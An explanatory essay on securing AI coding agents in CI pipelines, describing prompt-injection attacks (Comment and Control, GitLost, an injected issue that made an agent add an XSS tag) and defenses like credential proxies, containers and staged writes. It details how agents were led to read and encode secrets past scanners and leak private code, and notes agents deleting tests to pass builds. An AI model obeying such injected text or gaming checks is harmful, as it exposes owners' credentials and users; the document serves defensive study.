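An attacker can use a stolen credential within seconds, so some newer designs keep credentials where the agent can't read them. In April 2026, an attack named Comment and Control showed that hiding credentials from the agent's shell isn't enough.

### Agents that posted their own credentials

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, developed the attack with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. It worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The attack's name plays on "command and control", the usual term for the channel attackers use to direct malware. GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen data, so the attacker needed no server.

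In the attack on Claude, Guan put visible instructions in a pull request's title. The agent ran commands, found its model key and the repository token, and reported them as findings of its security review. For Gemini, he added text imitating a section of trusted content to an issue, and the agent posted its own key in a public comment. Workflows started both agents automatically. In the Copilot attack, a developer had to assign the issue to Copilot, but wouldn't have seen the instructions because they were in an HTML comment.

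Copilot is the most informative case because GitHub had given it three protections. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* explains how the attack got past each one. GitHub removed sensitive environment variables from the shell where the agent ran commands, but the shell's parent process still had them, and a command in the shell could read them from there. A scanner looked for credentials in the agent's output, but the agent encoded them first. A firewall limited where the agent could connect, but the agent sent the credentials out in an ordinary Git push, which it was allowed to make. Four credentials leaked, including the repository token and a token for Copilot's own service.

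In GitInject's tests, the Gemini key was stolen through the same gap between the shell and the program that started it. If that program calls the model directly, it has to keep the key in memory on the machine where the agent runs commands.

### How the vendors responded

All three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated its flaw critical and paid Guan $100. Its fix blocked one command-line tool, but Guan thought the agent should have only the tools a security review requires. He told SecurityWeek that the attack would still work in principle with different text, though he hadn't attempted a full bypass. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to its agent's standing instructions but didn't change the agent's tools. GitHub paid $500 and classified the problem as a known architectural limitation.

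According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the three published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, an identifier that vulnerability scanners use to recognise a known flaw. Anthropic had known about its flaw since October 2025 and had updated the security advice in its documentation. Pinning the action to a specific version is normally good practice, but a team that had done so would have kept the vulnerable version and received no alert. Anthropic did assign a CVE to a later flaw in Claude Code, which Novee demonstrated in August 2026, although Underhill notes that it did so only after issuing several patches.

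### The file reader outside the sandbox

In June 2026, Microsoft published a similar finding about the Claude Code Action. If a workflow lets people without write access start the action, the action automatically removes sensitive variables from the environment where the agent runs shell commands. It can also run those commands in a sandbox. But the agent's file-reading tool ran inside the agent's main process, outside the sandbox. In a lab test, a hostile prompt made the agent use this tool to read the main process's variables, which included the key for Claude. The agent then altered the key so that GitHub's secret scanner didn't recognise it.

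Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128, which stops the file reader from opening certain system files. The fix blocks one way to read the key but leaves the key in the same place, so any other tool that runs in the main process needs a similar restriction. Such gaps can be hard to find. Microsoft's researchers had a frontier model examine the action from the outside for an hour, and it found nothing useful. They found the flaw after giving the model the action's code and directing its work.

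Microsoft recommends that a workflow never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that answers strangers' issues has to read untrusted input and isn't much use if it can't reply, so the practical choice is to remove its access to secrets.

### Containers with separate credentials

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows to let an agent work in a runner without holding any secret. It runs on an ordinary Actions runner but divides the runner into containers. Each container has its own view of the machine's files, processes and network, but they all share one operating-system kernel.

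GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes an agent container surrounded by three trusted containers. A firewall container lets the agent's web traffic reach only domains on an allowlist. An API proxy holds the model's API key. A gateway manages the agent's tools and their credentials through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The firewall's setup program drops its permission to change the network rules before it starts the agent.

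Suppose a stranger reports a bug and a workflow starts an agent to look for the cause. A call to the model goes as follows:

1. The agent's program prepares a request containing the issue and the maintainers' instructions. It has no model key to attach.
2. It sends the request to the API proxy, which has the key in its own container. The proxy makes the authenticated call to the model's provider, still within the firewall's limits.
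3. The provider's answer comes back through the proxy. The agent receives the text but not the key.

If the agent then wants to read an older issue about the same bug, the request takes a different route:

1. The agent asks for the issue through MCP. The firewall checks that the gateway's address is on its list and lets the request through.
2. The gateway passes the request to a GitHub tool server, which it started in another container with a GitHub token. The workflow's author can enable tools for reading issues and listing commits while leaving out the one that deletes a repository.
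3. The tool server uses the token to get the issue from GitHub and returns only the text.

The agent's job has read-only permissions. To comment on the issue, the agent leaves a proposed comment for a later job that has permission to post.

This design would have removed much of what Guan's Copilot attack depended on. Reading the variables of the agent's main program would not have revealed a model key, and the agent would have had no token for pushing the results. GitHub describes how the design should work but doesn't report any attempts to break it.

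### Files the agent still needs

Taking credentials away from the agent's program doesn't help if the agent can read the ones that earlier steps left on the disk. A container with none of the runner's files would be safest, but it would lack the compilers and other tools that earlier steps installed.

GitHub gives the agent's container a read-only view of the runner's whole file system, with empty folders placed over selected paths. The agent can run the installed compiler but can't see what is in the covered folders. GitHub decided against reinstalling the tools inside the container because that would duplicate the existing setup and require access to more network destinations.

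This works only if GitHub has covered the right folders. Its documentation describes the arrangement differently from its blog post. The documentation says the mode mounts only some system directories as read-only and gives the agent read and write access to the home and temporary directories. Many tools save logins in the home directory, so a team should check which files the agent can open and avoid logging in to a cloud account earlier in the same job.

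The design also depends on the components that enforce it. A flaw in the kernel, the container software, the firewall or the gateway could let the agent escape its container, and GitHub acknowledges that the higher layers of protection may then fail too. The design isn't intended to protect against covert channels, in which a program leaks information through something not meant for communication, such as the timing of its requests.

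### Using a key without holding it

An agent that can't read a key may still be able to use it. GitHub warns that the API proxy doesn't check which program inside the agent's container is calling it. If the agent installs a malicious package, the package can send its own requests to the model at the owner's expense.

This is still a considerable improvement. The package can use the key only while the job runs and only through the proxy, which records its requests. A copied key would work from anywhere until the owner revoked it.

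Likewise, a hijacked agent can't steal the GitHub token, but it can ask the tool server for anything the token and the enabled tools allow. If that includes reading a private repository, the agent may be able to leak the code in a public comment. A scanner that looks for keys and passwords would probably miss this leak. The token therefore needs a narrow scope even when it is in another container.

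### Adding credentials on the way out

Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes another way to keep credentials away from an agent. Sandboxes is a platform on which companies can run coding agents or other untrusted code. A small program outside the sandbox, called an outbound handler, receives each web request and can attach a credential before forwarding it. This lets an agent make authenticated requests to GitHub, for example, without holding the credential.

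The handler has to see inside encrypted traffic to do this. Cloudflare creates a certificate authority for each sandbox, which the sandbox trusts, and keeps the authority's private key outside the sandbox. A company can also use a different credential for each sandbox. If it runs agents for two customers, for example, one customer's agent doesn't have to use a credential that can open the other's repositories.

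GitHub's gateway offers the agent a list of tools, while the handler in Cloudflare's example attaches the same token to every request for `github.com`. An agent behind that handler could delete a repository without ever seeing the token, if the token allowed it. Developers can prevent this by limiting the token's permissions or programming the handler to refuse such requests.

Cloudflare also lets a company change the network rules while the sandbox is running. In its example, the sandbox can reach GitHub and npm while it installs packages, and then loses all web access. If the agent reads a hostile instruction after that, it can't send anything out over the web. This suits tasks whose dependencies are known at the start, because an agent that needs another package later will have to stop or get the network reopened. An agent running inside the sandbox still needs a route to its model.

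For work on a developer's own machine, withholding credentials may be simpler than adding them outside the agent's environment. The Copilot app has a local sandbox, in public preview, that can exclude the developer's saved Git and GitHub logins from an agent's session, according to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale*. The agent then can't push over an authenticated web connection, so the developer has to push the changes herself. If the computer can't enforce the chosen policy, the command fails instead of running unprotected. But Copilot can suggest running a blocked operation outside the sandbox unless an administrator has disabled this. The sandbox doesn't cover Copilot's cloud sessions.

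### A temporary runner is not an isolated one

GitHub discards a job's virtual machine when the job ends, so an attacker can't leave a program on it to attack the next job. This doesn't limit what the agent can reach while the job is running, which Microsoft points out can still include credentials.

| Problem | Does a temporary runner prevent it? | Does isolating the agent prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
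| Malware stays on the machine and attacks the next job | Yes | Not by itself, on a machine that runs several jobs |
| The agent reads a cloud login that an earlier step left on the disk | No | Yes, if the agent's container doesn't expose the file |
| The agent sends private code to an attacker's server | No | Yes, if egress control blocks the server |
| The agent poisons a build cache that a release job uses later | No, because the cache outlasts the runner | Only if the agent can't write to the cache |

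Organisations that run their own machines may have neither protection. If an agent can change files on a machine that later builds a release, keeping the publishing token out of the agent's job does little to protect the token. The agent could alter a build tool and get the token when the release job runs the tool.

### A firewall outside the virtual machine

GitHub-hosted runners have traditionally been able to connect to any address on the internet. In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub announced a firewall that would let organisations restrict this for all workflows, including those without agents. It would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so even an attacker with full control of the machine couldn't change the rules. The firewall in Agentic Workflows runs in a container on the runner and doesn't have this protection.

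The planned firewall would let an organisation set encryption requirements and restrict web requests by domain, IP address and HTTP method, which distinguishes requests that fetch data from those that submit it. A monitoring mode would record each connection and the job, step and command that made it. A team could list the destinations its normal builds used over a few weeks, then block all others. But this list would be less complete for an agent, which may need a different site for each bug it investigates.

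When GitHub published the roadmap on 26 March 2026, it aimed to release a public preview of this firewall in six to nine months, between late September and late December. As of December, the release is unconfirmed, so teams can't count on having the firewall until they see it in their own settings.

GitHub's package firewall, a different product with a similar name, reached public preview on 20 October. It checks software packages before a runner, laptop or coding agent installs them. GitHub (2026) says administrators can block packages with known malware or vulnerabilities and delay the installation of new versions for a set period. The delay gives researchers time to notice a malicious release. The Cline release, for example, was available for only about eight hours, so a one-day delay would have kept it out.

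The package firewall doesn't control the runner's other connections. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026) explains that a developer turns the firewall on by pointing npm at it. An agent that can change npm's settings might be able to point npm back at the public registry. An egress firewall could prevent this by blocking the public registry and allowing only the package firewall.

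Since 2024, companies that use Microsoft's Azure cloud have also been able to place GitHub-hosted runners inside their own private Azure network, where their existing firewall rules apply automatically (GitHub (2024)). This gives an agent fewer ways to send data out, but it may give the agent access to more data, because one purpose of the feature is to let workflows reach internal databases and storage. A company that moves an agent's runner into this network therefore also needs to limit which internal systems the runner can reach.

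### Every allowed destination is a possible exit

Few useful agents can work without network access, because they need to reach their model and most programming tasks involve packages from a registry. GitHub provides ready-made lists of allowed sites for Agentic Workflows, so an author can allow the usual Python or JavaScript sites with one word. Agentic Workflows' strict mode rejects wildcards, which would allow every address under a domain.

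An allowlist controls where data goes but not whose account receives it. Anyone can open an account on a public code host or package registry. If the agent can submit data to such a site, an attacker could plant text containing a login for their account and instructions to upload the project's code there. The agent could do this without any of the owner's credentials.

Allowing only requests that fetch data makes leaks harder but doesn't prevent them all, because a request's address can also carry information. SC Media reports that one of Novee's attacks on Claude Code sent stolen data in encoded requests to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. Blocking large, reputable sites would prevent leaks through them, but many projects depend on those sites.

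GitHub's Agentic Workflows also uses its list of allowed domains to filter outsiders' text. Before the agent reads the text, the system removes any web address whose domain isn't on the list. An author who allows a site so that a build can download one file also lets strangers send the agent links to other pages on that site.

GitHub's containers make misuse easier to investigate because the firewall logs destinations, the API proxy logs model requests, and the gateway logs the tools the agent used. Together, these logs could show that an agent read a private file shortly before contacting an unfamiliar site. They don't stop the transfer, though, and it may finish long before anyone reads them.

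Some tasks also need credentials that a web proxy can't easily supply. For example, a project's tests may log in to a database with a password. Cloudflare's handlers work on web requests, and the database may use a different protocol. The team could build a separate service to make the connection, but it would often be easier to give the agent a temporary database filled with invented data, whose password would be harmless if it leaked. However, the agent may not be able to reproduce a bug that occurs only with real customer records.

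### Harmful code without a secret

Even an agent with no credentials and no route to an attacker's server can write a harmful change. Microsoft observed an attempt to exploit this in a fork of a large open-source documentation project. The project's AI workflow answered new issues, and its agent could search the repository, read files and create a pull request. An issue disguised as a request for a diagnostic feature contained step-by-step instructions for adding an invisible image tag to a page, and the agent followed them.

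If a maintainer or an automated rule had merged the change, the page would have run the attacker's code in each visitor's browser and sent their session tokens to the attacker. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using the fork to test the method before trying it elsewhere. The credentials at risk belonged to the site's future visitors, so the attacker didn't need write access to the repository or anything stored on the runner.

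A harmful change can also reach the project's own secrets later. An agent in a container with no secrets and restricted outgoing traffic might edit a test script so that it sends environment variables to an outside server. The edited script could do little there, but after the merge an ordinary workflow might run it with a cloud key and unrestricted internet access.

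## If agents only propose changes, who checks and approves them?

An agent that holds no secrets can still propose a harmful change, so in staged writes a separate component checks each proposal and carries it out. GitHub's version, called safe outputs, is part of Agentic Workflows, which entered public preview on 11 June 2026 (GitHub (2026)) and became generally available on 28 October. It covers the Free, Team and Enterprise plans, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*.

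### One proposed pull request

Suppose a stranger reports that the company's library crashes on empty files, and a workflow starts an agent to fix it. The workflow's author has allowed the agent to propose one pull request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) and GitHub's *Threat Detection* describe what happens next:

1. The agent reads the issue and the code with a read-only token, and edits its own copy of the files.
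2. It calls a tool to request a pull request, giving a title and a description. A gateway checks that the request has the right form and adds it to a file. Nothing in the repository has changed yet.
3. The agent's job ends. GitHub stores the file of requests, along with a patch containing the agent's edits.
4. A threat-detection job examines the requests and the patch for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. If it flags anything, or fails to finish, the jobs that write to GitHub don't run.
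5. A job with write permission downloads the requests. It checks their form and number, cleans the text, removes links to domains that aren't allowed (if the author has set a list), and checks which repository each request targets.
6. If the request passes, the job opens the pull request. By default, it adds a footer linking to the workflow run that produced it.

If an agent requests more pull requests than the limit allows, the job rejects all of them. With a limit of one, a hijacked agent that requested fifty would get none. The job also cannot write to any other repository unless the author has listed it by its exact name.

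GitHub uses the similar term "staged mode" for a preview in which the last job only reports what it would have done. This is useful for trying out a new workflow, but a staged write doesn't require it.

### Fixed checks and a model's judgement

The limit on pull requests and the list of repositories are fixed checks, so prompt injection can't get a second pull request through, however persuasive the text is. But these checks don't assess the quality of the one pull request they allow. If the stranger's issue led the agent to weaken a login check as well as fix the crash, the request would still have the right form, number and target. GitHub acknowledges that an agent can produce inappropriate content that looks legitimate and stays within its limits.

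The threat-detection job is meant to catch some of these cases by judging what the change means. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent. It receives the workflow's purpose and the agent's output, and reports whether it detects any of the three threats. The job could notice the weaker login check, but an attacker could also influence it by including a comment in the patch addressed to the model that checks it. A second copy of the same model may also miss whatever the first one missed.

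An author can choose a different engine, add conventional scanners or switch the job off. The added steps need checking too. One example in GitHub's documentation sends the agent's output to Llama Guard, a model that labels text "safe" or "unsafe". The script accepts the output if the label contains "safe", but "unsafe" also contains "safe", so a team that copied the script would accept output that Llama Guard had rejected.

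Agents can also affect later runs through the memory they keep in a cache. GitHub's specification sorts runs into four levels of trust and stops a less trusted run from writing to memory that a more trusted run will read. This addresses the same kind of attack as the poisoned cache at Cline, but it covers only agents' memory, not the other caches a build might use.

These protections apply only to writes that go through safe outputs. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that they don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. For example, if an author gives the agent a token that can push code, the agent can push without recording a request. If an author adds a job that runs commands taken from the agent's output, the fixed checks don't protect that job. A team therefore has to read a workflow's configuration to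 judge whether it is safe.

### GitLost: a permitted comment with private contents

In July 2026, less than a month after the public preview began, the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, an attack on Agentic Workflows. The targeted workflow started when someone assigned an issue. Its agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026).

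The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a follow-up from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. In it, they asked the agent to read a private repository and post the contents as a comment. The agent posted the repository's README file on the public issue. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* notes that Noma published both the issue and the workflow run, so others can inspect the result.

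Such a comment breaks none of the rules that the fixed checks enforce. Commenting is permitted, the agent needs only one comment, and the comment goes to the public repository where the workflow runs. The default threat detection might flag the comment as the result of prompt injection, but it would have to detect that harmless-looking text came from a private source.

SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes the attacker as unauthenticated and needing only a single issue. This slightly oversimplifies the attack on this workflow. Outsiders can't normally assign issues on GitHub, so someone in the organisation, or an automation that assigns new issues, would have to start the agent. This is only a modest obstacle, because the issue was designed to look like ordinary work.

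According to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, the researchers said the flaw couldn't be fixed in code, and GitHub had not documented it. Expert Insights treats it as a misconfiguration. Both descriptions are partly right. No patch can guarantee that a model will ignore a plausible request, but a token that could read only the public repository would have prevented this leak. Safe outputs restrict what an agent can change, but calling an agent "read-only" is misleading if it can publish whatever it reads.

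A platform could also enforce a fixed rule that a run which has read a private repository can't write to a public one. The rule wouldn't need a model to recognise the attack, but it would block some legitimate uses, such as an agent consulting private documentation to answer a customer's public question.

### Two accounts, one person

If the developer who asked the agent for a change also approves the pull request, the platform may record two accounts, but only one person has been involved, so the change doesn't satisfy the two-party rule.

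GitHub has closed this gap for its own agent, Copilot. A developer who asks Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but her approval doesn't count towards the repository's required approvals. GitLab gets a similar result by listing the developer as the author, which it does to comply with standards such as SOC 2 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The protection depends on how the agent's change reaches the platform:

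| How the change arrives | Author on record | Can the same person's approval count? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot opens it at a developer's request | Copilot | No |
| GitLab's agent opens it at a developer's request | The developer | Not by default |
| An agent opens it with a developer's login | The developer | No on GitHub, and not by default on GitLab |
| GitLab's agent opens it on a schedule | A service account | Yes, unless another rule prevents it |
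| A bot opens it with a GitLab project access token | The bot | Yes, unless another rule prevents it |

The last case is an old gap that agents make easier to use. GitLab's *Merge requests*, a request to fix it, explains that maintainers can create a project access token with its own bot account. When they use the token to push code and open a merge request, GitLab attributes both to the bot. A maintainer who gives this token to an agent can then approve the agent's work as if it were someone else's.

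GitLab's defaults can also be changed. A project can let authors approve their own merge requests (GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*), and since version 18.2, administrators can exempt chosen service accounts and tokens from approval policies (GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies*). The exemption is meant for automation such as version updates, but administrators could also grant it to an agent's account. A project can also require approvers to enter their password or sign in again (GitLab). This helps when an agent works under a developer's login and might otherwise approve a colleague's change in that developer's name.

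GitHub's rule for Copilot doesn't quite match SLSA's two-party rule either. SLSA requires two people to review a change that an agent uploads. In a repository that requires one approval, a single colleague can approve Copilot's change, even if the developer who requested it never read it. Requiring two approvals would guarantee two reviewers, but both would have to be people other than the requester, and a small team may not have them.

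It can also be unclear who the requester is. Since August 2026, several people in a Microsoft Teams conversation have been able to steer the same Copilot session, though only those with write access can make it change code. Digital Magazin's *GitHub: Dritte Freigabe für Copilot-PRs aus Teams* reports that administrators can require an extra approval for pull requests started this way. This is a reasonable precaution because a colleague who helped plan the change in the chat may not be an independent reviewer.

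A required review is of little use if the agent can dismiss it. On GitHub, anyone with write access could once dismiss a review that was blocking a merge, according to Main Branch, a newsletter about GitHub. Repository owners can now name the people, teams and apps allowed to dismiss reviews. Unless they do, an agent with write access may be able to dismiss a review that blocks its own change.

### Can an AI be the second reviewer?

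GitHub, Anthropic and Cloudflare have all let AI reviewers approve changes. In September 2026, GitHub introduced a preview feature that lets Copilot's approval count towards the number of approvals a repository requires (GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026)). It is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they do a human reviewer's.

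Anthropic's Claude Ship, released in beta in November, follows an approval policy that a team writes in plain language and stores in its repository. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes and send others to a person. If the team also turns on GitHub's automatic merging, a pull request can be merged without human involvement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). Anthropic advises most customers to start in a mode where Claude only reports what it would have approved (Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026)).

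Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an internal system that uses up to seven specialised AI reviewers, approves clean changes and blocks those with serious problems. Cloudflare reports "impressive accuracy", but it was assessing its own system.

None of these approvals would count under SLSA, which requires a human approver. For teams that don't follow SLSA, GitHub's tests give some idea of how well an AI reviewer could do a second person's job. On a benchmark of 219 proposed changes to open-source projects, the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of critical bugs, and a pair of models from different companies caught 66.2%, still missing about a third (Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026)).

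Two-party review relies on the second reviewer catching bugs the first missed, but the small gain from the second model suggests that different models often miss the same bugs. If two reviewers each caught 61.3% of bugs and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch about 85%. The comparison is rough because the benchmark gave the pair the same budget as the single model.

The benchmark measured ordinary bugs, not changes designed to deceive a reviewer. GitInject showed that a hostile instruction file could make an AI reviewer overlook a security flaw. If that reviewer's approval counts, the attacker no longer needs a maintainer to trust the review. A single piece of hostile text might also influence both the agent that writes a change and the agent that reviews it, for example if the pull request quotes the stranger's issue.

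Since August, Copilot has been able to automatically review pull requests from bots, including those from its own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). A team that turns on Copilot's approvals should check whether they count toward the required approvals on these pull requests. If they do, a repository that requires one approval could merge a change that Copilot both wrote and approved.

In May, GitHub advised using automated review to filter changes before human review, not to replace it, according to @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's guide for reviewers. Less than four months later, GitHub let Copilot's approval satisfy a review requirement, which allows a team to replace a human reviewer with it. GitHub's own results better support the May advice. A tool that finds more than half of critical bugs is well worth running, but it is a weak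 substitute for the second of only two reviewers.

### Human review under load

The main argument for AI approval is that people can't keep up with the volume of changes. GitLab's *Get every merge request in front of the right reviewer, faster* (2026) cites Reuters figures that code changes on Meta's internal platforms grew by 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new features grew by 36%. If a team's changes grew by 220% and its reviewers had no extra time, a change that used to get 15 minutes of review would get less than five.

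In a November post included in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), GitHub also says people can't read every line of the growing volume of code. @IT reports that by May, Copilot had completed more than 60 million code reviews, and more than one in five reviews on GitHub involved an agent. These figures show how widely teams use AI review, but not whether it makes people review less carefully.

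Most of the public evidence on this question comes from companies that sell related products. According to Help Net Security, 40% of the 200 senior security and technology leaders surveyed by the security company ArmorCode said their biggest software security problem was the amount of AI-written code awaiting human review. The survey covers leaders' concerns and doesn't measure how many flaws reviewers miss. A study by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, found nearly twice as many critical runtime issues in AI-generated code as in peer-reviewed code written by engineers. But only the engineers' code is described as peer-reviewed, so the difference could come from who wrote the code, how well people reviewed it, or both.

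More encouragingly, Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team more than doubled the pull requests it merged between June and September, while the share it later reversed fell by over 40%. Automated review was only one part of the team's process, and nobody has independently checked the figures. A team may also leave a bad change in place because it hasn't noticed the problem. To measure review directly, researchers would have to plant known flaws in agent-written changes and count how many the reviewers found at different workloads.

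In the meantime, GitHub's May guide suggests that reviewers look first for changes that weaken the checks later changes must pass. An agent asked to make a failing build pass may delete the test, lower the required test coverage, or add a command that makes the build succeed even when the test fails. The guide also warns about code that passes every test but omits a permission check on a code path the tests never reach. For a bug fix, reviewers should ask for a test that fails before the change and passes after it. They should ask the agent to split a pull request whose purpose doesn't fit in one sentence.

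### Which changes need a person's approval?

A team could require a person to approve every change an agent writes. The main advantage is that nobody has to predict which changes are dangerous. For example, a policy that let an AI approve documentation changes would have sent the attack that Microsoft observed on a documentation project to an AI for approval instead of a person. If the policy is a file in a public repository, an attacker can also read it and design a change that avoids human review.

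The case for asking people to approve only high-risk changes is that their attention is limited. Someone who has approved forty harmless dependency updates may skim the forty-first change, even if it edits the release workflow. GitHub makes a similar argument in its specification, calling manual approval gates a bottleneck that defeats the purpose of automation. With fewer approvals to give, reviewers can spend longer on changes to workflow files, permissions and releases, which affect who can use the project's credentials and what reaches its users.

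That list should also include build and test scripts, because workflows run them with credentials, and agents' instruction files, because later agents will treat them as trusted. It should include the approval policy file too. Claude's approvals become active once a connected repository has such a file on its default branch, so an agent that could get a change to that file approved might loosen the rules for its next change.

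The team also has to decide whether a fixed rule or a model sorts the changes. An attacker can't use persuasive text to manipulate a rule based on file paths, but the rule doesn't account for what a change does. A model can take that into account, but it can be wrong or manipulated. Claude Ship lets teams write classifiers in natural language. GitHub's Copilot tools offer a similar option for an agent's individual actions, in which a model allows requests it considers clearly safe and passes the rest to the developer (GitHub (2026)). A cautious team could use the path rule to decide which changes a person must always review, and let the model add changes to that list but never remove them.

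People can also control what an agent's change does before it is merged. By default, Copilot's cloud agent asks permission before each write, though a team can turn on an autopilot mode (Help Net Security, *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents*, 2026). GitHub also does not run workflows on Copilot's pull requests until someone approves the run, and it advises that person to check for changes to workflow files before approving. An administrator can turn off this approval requirement.

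Selective approval is safest where merging a change gives it little access to production or credentials. If every merge to the main branch goes straight into production, even a change to a help page is a release, and no one can stop it after the merge. Requiring a separate approval for releases gives the team time to find a bad change before it reaches users. But workflows on the main branch may execute the change as soon as it is merged, so the team first needs to know which credentials those workflows hold.
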